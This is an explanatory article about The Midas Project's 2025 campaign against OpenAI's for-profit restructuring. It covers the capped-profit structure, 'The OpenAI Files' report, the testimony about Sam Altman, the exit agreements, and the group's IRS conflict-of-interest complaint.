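# The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston and "The OpenAI Files": a watchdog's campaign against OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

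## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the group that opposed changing it

Tyler Johnston is the founder and executive director of The Midas Project, a small US nonprofit that monitors whether AI companies keep their promises. In 2025 the group campaigned against OpenAI's plan to turn the business behind ChatGPT into a more conventional company. With another advocacy group, the Tech Oversight Project, it compiled a critical report called "The OpenAI Files". It also filed a complaint with the US tax authority and helped gather more than 10,000 signatures for an open letter. OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston for documents, Futurism reported. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, on terms noticeably different from those it had first proposed.

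The dispute was about who controls OpenAI and who gets the money if its technology proves as valuable as the company expects. Years earlier, OpenAI had settled both questions with an unusual structure.

### The nonprofit and the profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, among them Sam Altman (now chief executive), Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind, the leading AI company of the time. They did not want a company that answers to shareholders to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. In 2025, legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees signed the open letter *Not for Private Gain*, which collects the relevant documents. According to OpenAI's articles of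 incorporation, the charity exists "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and not for anyone's private gain.

That purpose does not require OpenAI to build anything. Brockman once said, "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to AGI first.

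A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe a fiduciary duty to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they neglect it. OpenAI's directors were therefore legally bound to pursue its mission.

Donations initially funded OpenAI. In *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*, OpenAI (2024) put the total at $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits. By 2019 the company estimated that AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion, far more than it could raise in donations, so it created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) announced the subsidiary in *OpenAI LP* as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial stake, in paperwork that opened with a big purple warning box. Only a minority of directors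 could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including those on payouts.

The cap limited how much each investor could take out. OpenAI set it at 100 times the sum invested for the first round, negotiated the figure with each investor, and expected lower multiples later. TechCrunch gave an example in 2019 in which someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

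Some critics thought a cap that high was no limit at all, and TechCrunch suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have been enough ($100 million or $200 million in the same example). The objection is fair for an ordinary start-up, but the cap was meant for an outcome that most companies never have to plan for. OpenAI argued that a company that built AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors, so nearly all of that value would be above the cap. Altman said in 2020 that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", roughly everything that anyone could ever reach, and that it was not okay for one group of investors to have this.

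### The plan of December 2024

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed to replace this arrangement. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

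OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise money. Large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors willing to back it on that scale needed conventional equity. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, and that the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business. OpenAI expected the new plan to make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced charities in history.

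But the first of those complaints describes what OpenAI intended in 2019, when it designed its structure to stop investors' interests from competing with the mission on equal terms. *Not for Private Gain* made this case in April 2025 and argued that no amount of money would serve the charity's purpose better than control of one of the world's leading AI companies.

They also explained what PBC law would change. A PBC's directors must consider shareholders' financial interests and may weigh the public benefit against them. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue directors for weighing these interests badly, and shareholders have strong reasons to want the balance tipped toward returns. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* also states that the board decides how to weigh the interests.

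The signatories also asked OpenAI why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress in May 2023 had become obstacles a year later. Altman had testified that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and had listed the safeguards: nonprofit control, the directors' duty to the mission, a majority of independent directors, the profit caps, and the reservation of AGI technology for the nonprofit to govern. OpenAI had explained why investors disliked these safeguards, but not why the mission could do without them.

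The letter went to Kathy Jennings, attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta, attorney general of California, where it has its headquarters. OpenAI needed the agreement of both. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that other opponents included Musk, who was suing OpenAI and Altman for betraying the founding principles, and charities that had petitioned the same two offices.

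### The revision of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI backed down and announced in *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would stay in control. The board had made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The business would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, which would be a large shareholder in it. Altman promised to replace the profit caps with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Bret Taylor, the board's chair, called the result "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

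That is hard to accept as a description of the money. If the investor's $10 million grows to $5 billion under ordinary stock, the investor keeps all of it, including the $4 billion that would have gone to the nonprofit. In exchange, the nonprofit gets its own shares, so it participates from the first dollar instead of waiting for investors to reach their caps. It probably does better this way if OpenAI becomes merely a large company, and worse if OpenAI builds the artificial general intelligence it says it is building. How much worse depends on the size of the nonprofit's holding, which Taylor declined to disclose to reporters.

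Altman argued for dropping the caps because they had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but made less sense in a world of many. That reasoning is relevant to how likely an enormous windfall is, but doesn't settle who should have it if one comes.

OpenAI said that the nonprofit would control the PBC through the power to appoint its directors, remove them at any time for any reason, and veto a sale of the company or a change of mission. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) argued that this was much weaker than what it replaced. Michael Dorff teaches business law at UCLA, and Tyler Whitmer runs a legal advocacy nonprofit and helped organize the April letter. OpenAI's old governing documents required it to put the mission ahead of profit in everything it did, but Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose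 profit over purpose, even when a charity has picked every member of the board. Dorff and Whitmer wanted OpenAI to write the priority of the mission into the PBC's own charter, along with some detail on what "safe" and "benefits all of humanity" mean.

They were equally worried about enforcement. The attorneys general could sue the nonprofit over how the business was run because the nonprofit ran it. Once a separate board made the decisions, a state might win its case against the charity and find that the charity lacked the power to comply. A second letter to the attorneys general raised the same concern. Lawfare summarized it as a warning that key decision-makers would lose their "primary fiduciary duty" to the charitable mission.

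The nonprofit's power to dismiss directors at will may not give it enough control, because Taylor expected the same people to sit on both boards, at least at first, and they would be unlikely to dismiss themselves.

OpenAI had thus conceded the principle but left most of the terms open, and Bonta's office said its review was continuing. There was still reason to campaign, and The Midas Project had spent about a year preparing for this kind of campaign.

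### The Midas Project

Johnston started the group in early 2024 and introduced it that June in a forum post, *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024), as an AI safety organization that would use public advocacy to push companies toward stronger self-governance. The name refers to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. AI researchers use the story as a warning about powerful systems with badly specified goals, and the group extends the warning to the companies that build them.

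Johnston worked in animal welfare before he moved to AI. At the time, he described his job at The Humane League, which campaigns for better treatment of farmed animals, in an interview with Amber, a freelance writer. Staff first approach a company privately, with evidence that its customers object to, say, battery cages for hens. If that fails, they go public with demonstrations, newspaper articles and social media posts until the bad publicity costs the company more than the reform would. Then they go to its competitors and point to what happened. Johnston reasoned that a dozen executives are easier to influence than ten million shoppers. The cage-free share of hens had risen from 5% to 36% since 2015, and he said people attributed the rise to such campaigns.

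In that conversation he doubted that AI risk was ready for public outreach ("I don't know if we're ready for that"), but by 2024 he had changed his mind. In the launch post he described the dangers of AI as partly a market failure, in which companies race and cut corners while consumers who would prefer more caution have no obvious way to show it through their purchases. He thought regulation was the most promising remedy but was coming too slowly, so The Midas Project would single out the least responsible companies and press them to meet the industry's standard.

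Johnston conceded that campaigns of this kind can do harm. He thinks those against nuclear power and genetically modified crops went too far, but defends his own by arguing that AI is uniquely dangerous. At the time he also sat on the board of PauseAI, which takes a harder line on AI development than The Midas Project, whose central values include a "pro-technology attitude". In a separate post, he warned that being sure a pressure campaign changes the right incentives is harder than it looks.

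The first target was Cognition, a start-up whose coding agent, Devin, can browse the web and run the code it writes. Cognition had published no safety policy that Johnston could find and had not answered his emails. One reader objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models and that the serious risks lay with the developers who train them. Johnston broadly agreed, but replied that he had picked a small company on purpose, much as animal campaigners had started with local restaurants that served foie gras and worked up to McDonald's.

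Another reader complained that the group, which asks others for openness, named nobody on its website. Johnston answered that advocacy groups commonly list no staff, that he wanted to shield contributors from powerful enemies, and that public filings would show the group's funding and leadership. The reader pointed out that his examples were large, established organizations.

The Cognition campaign produced an acceptable use policy, well short of the risk evaluations Johnston had asked for. In a fundraising appeal in late 2024, he wrote that The Midas Project did not yet have a strong record of changing what companies do, and that he would rather close it than run it at its current size indefinitely. He was its only full-time employee. The group had spent less than $25,000 since the summer and had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000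 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project*. Johnston was seeking another $119,000, and had heard that some institutions found work this adversarial too risky to fund.

The Midas Project relied partly on small donors and volunteers. Most participants in its campaigns are unpaid. They post online and email or call people at the targeted companies. Under its funding rules, the group accepts no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders, and it may refuse any gift that could reasonably compromise its independence or appear to. By 2026 its work had expanded to include the AI industry's political spending. Obsolete reported that Johnston tracked payments by a nonprofit linked to the super PAC Leading the Future.

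Transparency is the campaign's consistent demand. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, Johnston argued that openness is crucial while technical solutions to AI safety have not been found, and that public pressure can work against much larger companies.

In written comments, Johnston argued that a voluntary safety promise is harder to drop than skeptics think. A company that abandons one looks hypocritical to its employees, partners and regulators, and the teams and procedures it set up tend to persist. It may also face legal liability if it used the promise to sell a product or win over investors, though Johnston admitted that he was no expert on this and had no examples to hand. Most of these pressures depend on somebody noticing the change, and he gave that job to his group. He did not think promises were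 enough, and wrote that AI labs "need fierce scrutiny and binding constraints". When he graded the companies' safety frameworks in February 2025, he found both compliance and quality much worse than he had hoped.

The decision about OpenAI lay partly outside the company, so Johnston adapted the method. While the December plan still stood, *Tyler Johnston's Shortform* offered a simple online form for writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. He reasoned that a batch of polite, thoughtful letters might carry some weight, because both officials are elected and he had found almost no examples of the public writing to such officials in large numbers. He did not expect the conversion to be blocked, but he thought enough scrutiny might change its value and terms.

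## The OpenAI Files: the report of June 2025

Anyone who wanted to write to the attorneys general about OpenAI had to piece the story together from years of news articles, court filings and company blog posts. Johnston had been collecting such material for about a year, and he turned it into a website in the last month before publication. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project released it as *The OpenAI Files* on June 18, 2025. It runs to more than 50 pages and over 10,000 words, according to Hayden Field's Verge article, *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*.

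The two groups drew on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, according to their press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The material was public and consisted of corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports. Most of the testimony is therefore what former employees had already published or told a journalist.

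The groups stated that they had received no money, editorial direction or help of any kind from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. They had reason to be explicit, because a month earlier OpenAI's lawyers had blamed a "false narrative" on powerful detractors, many of whom, Musk included, stood to profit if OpenAI faltered. The lawyers wrote this in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to Bonta, California's attorney general, answering a petition from a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. The groups' statement rests on their own word, but it is specific enough that a single payment from a competitor would disprove it.

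Johnston told Field that this was an archival project, and that readers should draw their own conclusions. But the site's front page describes the restructuring as the "final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". In the press release, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, accused Altman of having "repeatedly lied to board members". The site argues a case against OpenAI as well as archiving material, and that material supports some of its findings much better than others. The findings cover the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest on OpenAI's board. The groups raised those conflicts again in a tax complaint that summer.

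### The restructuring, in OpenAI's own words

The groups set two statements by OpenAI side by side on the front page, under the headings "Then" and "Now". In March 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had designed its capped-profit company to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it wrote that a PBC must "balance shareholder interests, stakeholder interests, and a public benefit interest".

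Readers can follow this comparison without having to trust a witness, which is its great advantage. It holds up even though it selects two sentences from the many thousands OpenAI has published, and even though the company had revised the December plan by June 2025. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI said it had told investors in the capped-profit company that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Three pages later, it acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against other interests.

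The groups drew three conclusions about the restructuring. The first was that OpenAI planned to remove the profit cap, as Altman had announced. They also reported a change that OpenAI had not publicized: the company had made the cap rise by 20% a year, which doubles it about every four years.

They also concluded that OpenAI was presenting itself as preserving nonprofit control "while potentially disempowering the nonprofit". This is a legal inference from documents, and OpenAI disputed it, telling Bonta that the nonprofit would control the PBC just as it controlled the existing company. In a follow-up to their April letter, the organizers of Not For Private Gain tabulated which safeguards would survive the May plan. They entered "No by default" for the priority of the mission over profit and for a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. The word "potentially" matters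 because OpenAI could still put both safeguards into the PBC's governing documents, by choice or if the attorneys general insisted.

The third conclusion was that investors had pressed for the changes, and the groups wrote that OpenAI "has admitted" this. OpenAI had indeed told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that the investments it did secure "are conditioned on near-term structure changes". Fortune (2026) later described one such condition, under which the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless it restructured into a more conventional company with no caps on shareholders' profits.

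The groups also wrote that OpenAI was acting to "appease" investors who wanted unlimited returns. OpenAI's explanation in the letter was more careful. It blamed the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests" and argued that the alternative was worse for the mission. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. If OpenAI could not keep up, it said, AGI would belong to companies with no charitable purpose.

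The argument is serious, because a company bound to a mission does little good if it can't afford to be anywhere near the frontier. But the same argument would justify almost any concession that investors demand. The dispute is over how far OpenAI can loosen its obligations to the mission to raise money before the money stops serving that mission, and the letter sets no limit.

OpenAI also answered the charge that it had diverted charitable assets. According to the letter, when the nonprofit transferred assets to the capped-profit company in 2019, it received a capped stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation. The nonprofit would now exchange its interests for shares in the PBC. OpenAI said employees held stakes because it could not otherwise recruit the people it needed. It also said it was not unusual for a charity to own a business, citing the Mozilla Foundation, which controls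 the company that makes Firefox.

OpenAI had a weaker case when it said it was "just not true" that it proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. This denial was accurate for the plan as of mid-May, but the petitioners had written on April 9, almost four weeks before OpenAI changed the plan.

### The testimony about Altman

The findings on Altman's character rest mainly on what people said about him, and most of it concerns the week in November 2023 when the nonprofit's board dismissed him as chief executive. Hundreds of employees demanded his return, and he was back within five days.

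The front page quotes two of the most senior people at the company at the time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member who voted for the dismissal, said he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she did not "feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Neither chose to publish the remarks, which became public about a year and a half later in an article in The Atlantic by the journalist Karen Hao.

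Hao is also the source for a third account. Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites Hao's book *Empire of AI* as saying that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020, described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The front page also features a Washington Post article from December 2023 in which unnamed senior employees called Altman psychologically abusive.

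Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed Altman, said that after a paper of hers came out, he lied to her fellow directors "in order to try and push me off the board". Fortune (2024) observed that others had made similar accusations, and that without them one could put hers down to sour grapes over a failed coup. Her claim is hard for outsiders to check because it concerns private conversations.

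Another allegation, which is easier to check, comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the book, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Committees normally record their approvals, so OpenAI could refute the allegation by producing the records of the other two.

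The groups also alleged that senior employees had tried to remove Altman at each of the three major companies he has run, and that at his first start-up they had twice urged the board to do so over "deceptive and chaotic" behavior. They further alleged that Altman had misreported one director's views to another and had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had approved an exemption from a safety process.

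OpenAI's main answer was an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, after which Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that a loss of trust had led to his dismissal, Fortune (2024) reported. The firm never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's account of a 2026 New Yorker investigation. Six people involved in the review thought it seemed designed to limit transparency, according to Techzine, and it closed without clear findings on the allegations about Altman's integrity.

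In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI instead emphasized that it had since made changes, adding five independent directors within months, tightening its conflict of interest policy and opening a whistleblower hotline. It also said that virtually all its employees had supported Altman, and called it an "outrageous claim" that they had done so to protect their own stakes in the company.

In *New Things Have Come To Light*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the dismissal failed largely because Murati, Sutskever and the rest of the board would not tell employees what they were upset about. Much of the evidence has since come out in pieces. For instance, The New Yorker's reporters had Amodei's notes, which show that when Microsoft invested in 2019, his top safety demand was to preserve the Charter's promise to join forces with a rival that came close to AGI first. As the deal closed, he found that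 Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger.

Several people who worked closely with Altman distrusted him, and some said so under their own names. Their distrust doesn't prove that he lied on any particular occasion, and for most of the occasions in the report, the public has only one side's recollection.

### The exit agreements

The groups' charge that OpenAI had pressured departing employees into silence was much better documented. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticize it. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars.

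Altman posted that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already correcting its paperwork (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Fortune).

Then Vox obtained the documents. A separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles employees' equity on April 10, 2023. Those papers included provisions giving OpenAI wide power to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it.

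These papers prove only that Altman signed documents containing the power he said he had not known about, though Gizmodo wrote that they "suggest Altman did know". Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature is compatible with his account. It is less compatible with the clause being stray boilerplate, because several senior executives had put their names to the same scheme.

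Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault, according to a Vox passage that the blogger Hasnain reproduced. By that account, someone at OpenAI knew about the clause weeks before Vox reported it.

OpenAI quickly backed down, releasing most former employees from the agreements on May 23 and writing to them that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Questions from Congress continued, with Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, requesting copies of the revised agreements and the number of employees who had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose information to federal authorities.

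In June 2025, the groups were therefore reviving a grievance that OpenAI had largely remedied a year earlier. It still belonged in the report because it helps explain the rest of the evidence. Many of OpenAI's critics have spoken anonymously, including the people who talked to Kahn, who feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both.

### The promise of computing power

Those people were talking about a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. The company had set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It publicly promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the team's work over four years. Within a year, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team of about 25 people.

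Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. The quarterly budget gave it far less, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra graphics processors between budgets. Five of these people thought the shortage had grown worse after the failed dismissal of Altman, which cost the team Sutskever's influence. Another said it had been there from the start. Their disagreement about the cause makes their shared account of the shortage more convincing.

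Leike gave a shorter version under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic.

Nobody at OpenAI told the team how to count the 20%, so it is hard to say exactly when the company would have broken its promise. One source said it could have meant 20% in each of four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The words "secured to date" also tie the amount to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units of computing power, and the company's total doubled every year. OpenAI would have kept its promise by giving the team 5 units a year, which would have been 5% of the total in the first year and well under 1% in the fourth.

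In a summer 2024 letter posted on the U.S. Senate website, five senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. That was more than OpenAI had promised. NDTV reported that the company replied that it would uphold its promise over multiple years and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases. It had not responded to Kahn's questions. Because the promise's four-year period runs until mid-2027, OpenAI could still say in 2024 that it had not broken it. The wording of the promise is on record, but the evidence that OpenAI neglected it consists of Leike's posts and anonymous accounts. Usage figures from the company would be stronger evidence.

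The charge that OpenAI rushed its safety tests has a similar basis. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the Financial Times reported that testers now had days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, and an unnamed tester called this "reckless". After Leike's resignation, Altman and Brockman had promised "rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". In May 2025, OpenAI told Bonta that its commitment to safety was growing stronger as AI accelerated, citing its research and its practice of having people attack its models to find weaknesses.

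### What the groups proposed, and how the press responded

The groups proposed reforms under the title "A Vision for Change". They wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps, continue to put its mission first and accept oversight strong enough to hold it to its past commitments. They also wanted its leaders to be carefully vetted for integrity and conflicts of interest, and binding commitments to ensure that the benefits of AI are widely shared.

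These proposals were broader than Dorff and Whitmer's proposal to write the mission's priority into the PBC's charter. The two attorneys general could make the caps or the mission a condition of their consent, but new leadership was up to the nonprofit's board. The last board that tried to change the leadership had lost most of its members within days.

The press treated the report as a useful reference. Nolan noted that news outlets had already published much of the information over the years. Field made the same point about The Verge's own coverage, and wrote that the list of Altman's investments and the diagram of OpenAI's corporate structure were both the groups' "best guess". OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune.

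The compilation mostly helped readers compare OpenAI's newer plans with its earlier statements. A news story about the December plan has little room for what OpenAI wrote in 2019, and a reader who sees only the latest announcement can't tell that an earlier safeguard is missing. The timing also helped, because the attorneys general were still reviewing the revised plan, and the site gave them, and anyone who wanted to write to them, the record in one place.

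But collecting reports doesn't make any of them better founded, and the 200 sources are not all independent. The remarks by Sutskever, Murati and the Amodeis, for example, all came through one journalist. Quotations can also lose their original context. NASCUS's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*, a copy of a TechCrunch article by Rebecca Bellan, says that senior employees tried to oust Altman in 2023 over "deceptive and chaotic behavior". The report itself uses that phrase for the complaints at his first start-up, years before OpenAI existed.

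## The tax complaint, the open letter and OpenAI's subpoenas, July to October 2025

On July 10, 2025, The Midas Project took the conflicts of interest it had listed in "The OpenAI Files" to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The two attorneys general could hold the OpenAI nonprofit to its charitable purpose, but they could not rule on its federal tax exemption. When Bonta's office refused in April to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, it said that such questions were for the IRS, according to a letter OpenAI sent Bonta a month later.

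### What a charity may not do

Under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, a charity pays no income tax on its charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts. In return, the charity must not operate for the benefit of private interests. The strictest part of this rule bans private inurement, which is the passing of a charity's earnings or assets to insiders such as founders, directors and officers.

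A charity can still pay its insiders, as long as it pays no more than their work or property is worth. It can also own a business, as the Mozilla Foundation does. But Donald Summers, who runs a consultancy for nonprofits, told Fortune (2024) that nobody may buy and sell a charity for the benefit of private individuals.

The IRS can punish inurement by revoking the exemption. That mostly hurts the charity, so in 1996 Congress added a tax on the insider. If a charity gives a director shares worth $3 billion for work worth $1 billion, the director owes 25% of the $2 billion excess, or $500 million, and must also return the excess. A director who doesn't return it owes another 200%, or $4 billion. Fellow directors who knowingly approved the deal owe a much smaller tax. The rule also covers benefits that pass through a company the charity controls, so it would apply to shares in OpenAI's business.

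OpenAI had already given its defense in the letter to Bonta, where it argued that private benefits for employees and investors do not amount to inurement. This is generally correct. A charitable hospital, for example, can make its surgeons rich without breaking the rule. But whether a particular insider received too much depends on the price of each deal.

### Altman on both sides of the table

Altman ran the business and also sat on the board of the nonprofit, which had to negotiate its share of that business. The Midas Project argued that this put him on both sides of the negotiation and that he might receive equity worth billions, according to Singh (2025), in *OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman’s Alleged Tax Law Violations*. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion at the time, so a 1% stake would have been worth $3 billion.

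OpenAI replied that Altman had no direct equity in the company. It had said earlier that it had not decided on equity for its leaders.

This is a good answer on inurement. The IRS taxes benefits that an insider has received, and the prospect of shares isn't one. Even an actual award of shares might have been lawful if OpenAI could show that Altman's work was worth it. His salary of $76,001, which Fortune (2024) reported from the nonprofit's tax filing, would have helped OpenAI show that.

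But a director who hopes for shares in a company has a conflict of interest even before receiving any, because they have a reason to favor terms that make those shares valuable, even if the charity gets less. This problem falls under directors' fiduciary duty, which the attorneys general enforce. This part of the complaint was therefore stronger as a criticism of OpenAI's governance than as a tax case.

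The usual remedy is recusal, in which the director with a conflict stays out of the decision. If directors without a stake then approve the deal, compare its price with similar deals and record their reasons, tax law requires the IRS to presume the price is fair unless it can show otherwise.

Recusal only works if enough other directors are left, and The Midas Project named three more with business ties to OpenAI. Taylor, the chair, co-founded Sierra, which resells OpenAI's models to businesses. The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025) reported that the group valued Sierra at $4.5 billion. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, an OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, owns data centers, which become more valuable as demand for AI grows.

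OpenAI had listed all three men as independent directors in its letter to Bonta. The entry for Taylor gave his former posts at Salesforce, Twitter and Facebook and left out Sierra.

Their interests are real but not closely tied to the restructuring. Sierra and Quora would gain from cheap access to OpenAI's models, and Ogunlesi's firm from more spending on data centers, whatever share of OpenAI the nonprofit ended up with. These ties matter most when OpenAI signs a contract with one of the companies. If Altman and the other three had all recused themselves from the vote on the restructuring, five of the nine directors could still have voted.

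The complaint also covered Altman's private investments in companies that work with OpenAI, including the nuclear fusion company Helion, the biotechnology start-up Retro Biosciences, the payment processor Stripe, Reddit and the chipmaker Rain AI. The Midas Project estimated that he could gain hundreds of millions of dollars from such investments. But to prove inurement, the IRS would need a specific deal in which OpenAI paid too much, and neither Singh nor The Shib Daily reported one.

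### The Helion proposal and the House inquiry

The Wall Street Journal reported a more concrete example in April 2026: Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion. He had put $375 million of his own money into the company in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

At that price, $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion. Investors use the price of the latest purchase to value the whole company, so OpenAI's investment would also have raised the value of Altman's shares on paper. Even if he recused himself from the vote, he could still have been the person who brought the idea to OpenAI. Some employees stayed out of the Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their comments would end up in court.

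The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited this reporting in a letter to Altman on May 8, 2026. Its chairman, James Comer, wrote that the committee was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they hold a stake in. He also mentioned evidence from Musk's lawsuit that Brockman, OpenAI's president, held a percentage of Altman's family fund and stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman.

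After Altman returned in 2023, OpenAI's board created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest, but OpenAI had not disclosed the details. Comer was particularly interested in this committee. He asked for a briefing on it by May 22, and for all documents since 2015 on the committee and on OpenAI's conflict of interest policies.

The letter requests information and contains no finding against Altman. Comer relied on press reports and did not mention The Midas Project or its complaint, so there is no sign that the complaint prompted the inquiry. But he was asking about the right thing, because without the audit committee's records, outsiders can't tell whether anyone independent examined the Helion proposal or how they would have priced it.

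### Who paid for NextGenAI?

The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of using charitable grants to win customers. Its main example was NextGenAI, a consortium of 15 research institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. OpenAI was to fund it with $50 million in research grants, computing power and access to its models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research*. The complaint said recipients had to use OpenAI's tools. In posts about the case, The Midas Project wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit often gave credits for the company's own services, which "create captive customers" for the business.

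This would be a different offense from inurement, because the money would benefit a business and its investors rather than an insider. A charity may help private parties only as a side effect of its charitable work. But whether the offense occurred depends on who paid the $50 million. If OpenAI's business did, it was offering universities a discount, as software companies often do, and no charitable money was involved.

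The available figures suggest that the business, not the nonprofit, paid the $50 million committed to universities. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, reported gross receipts of only $691,271 on its tax return for 2024. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to date. That description would be wrong if the nonprofit had already made the $50 million commitment.

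Yet OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta about NextGenAI in a passage on the "nonprofit work" that the restructuring would help expand. The Midas Project's question deserves an answer if the nonprofit paid for NextGenAI, and if the business did, the lawyers were crediting the charity with what looks partly like a sales promotion.

The nonprofit did make smaller grants of its own. Fortune reported that some went to basic-income projects linked to Altman, though that doesn't mean he received any of the money. It also reported grants in 2023 for journalism ethics at New York University and for experiments in letting the public help decide the rules for AI systems.

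### Why the IRS has not answered

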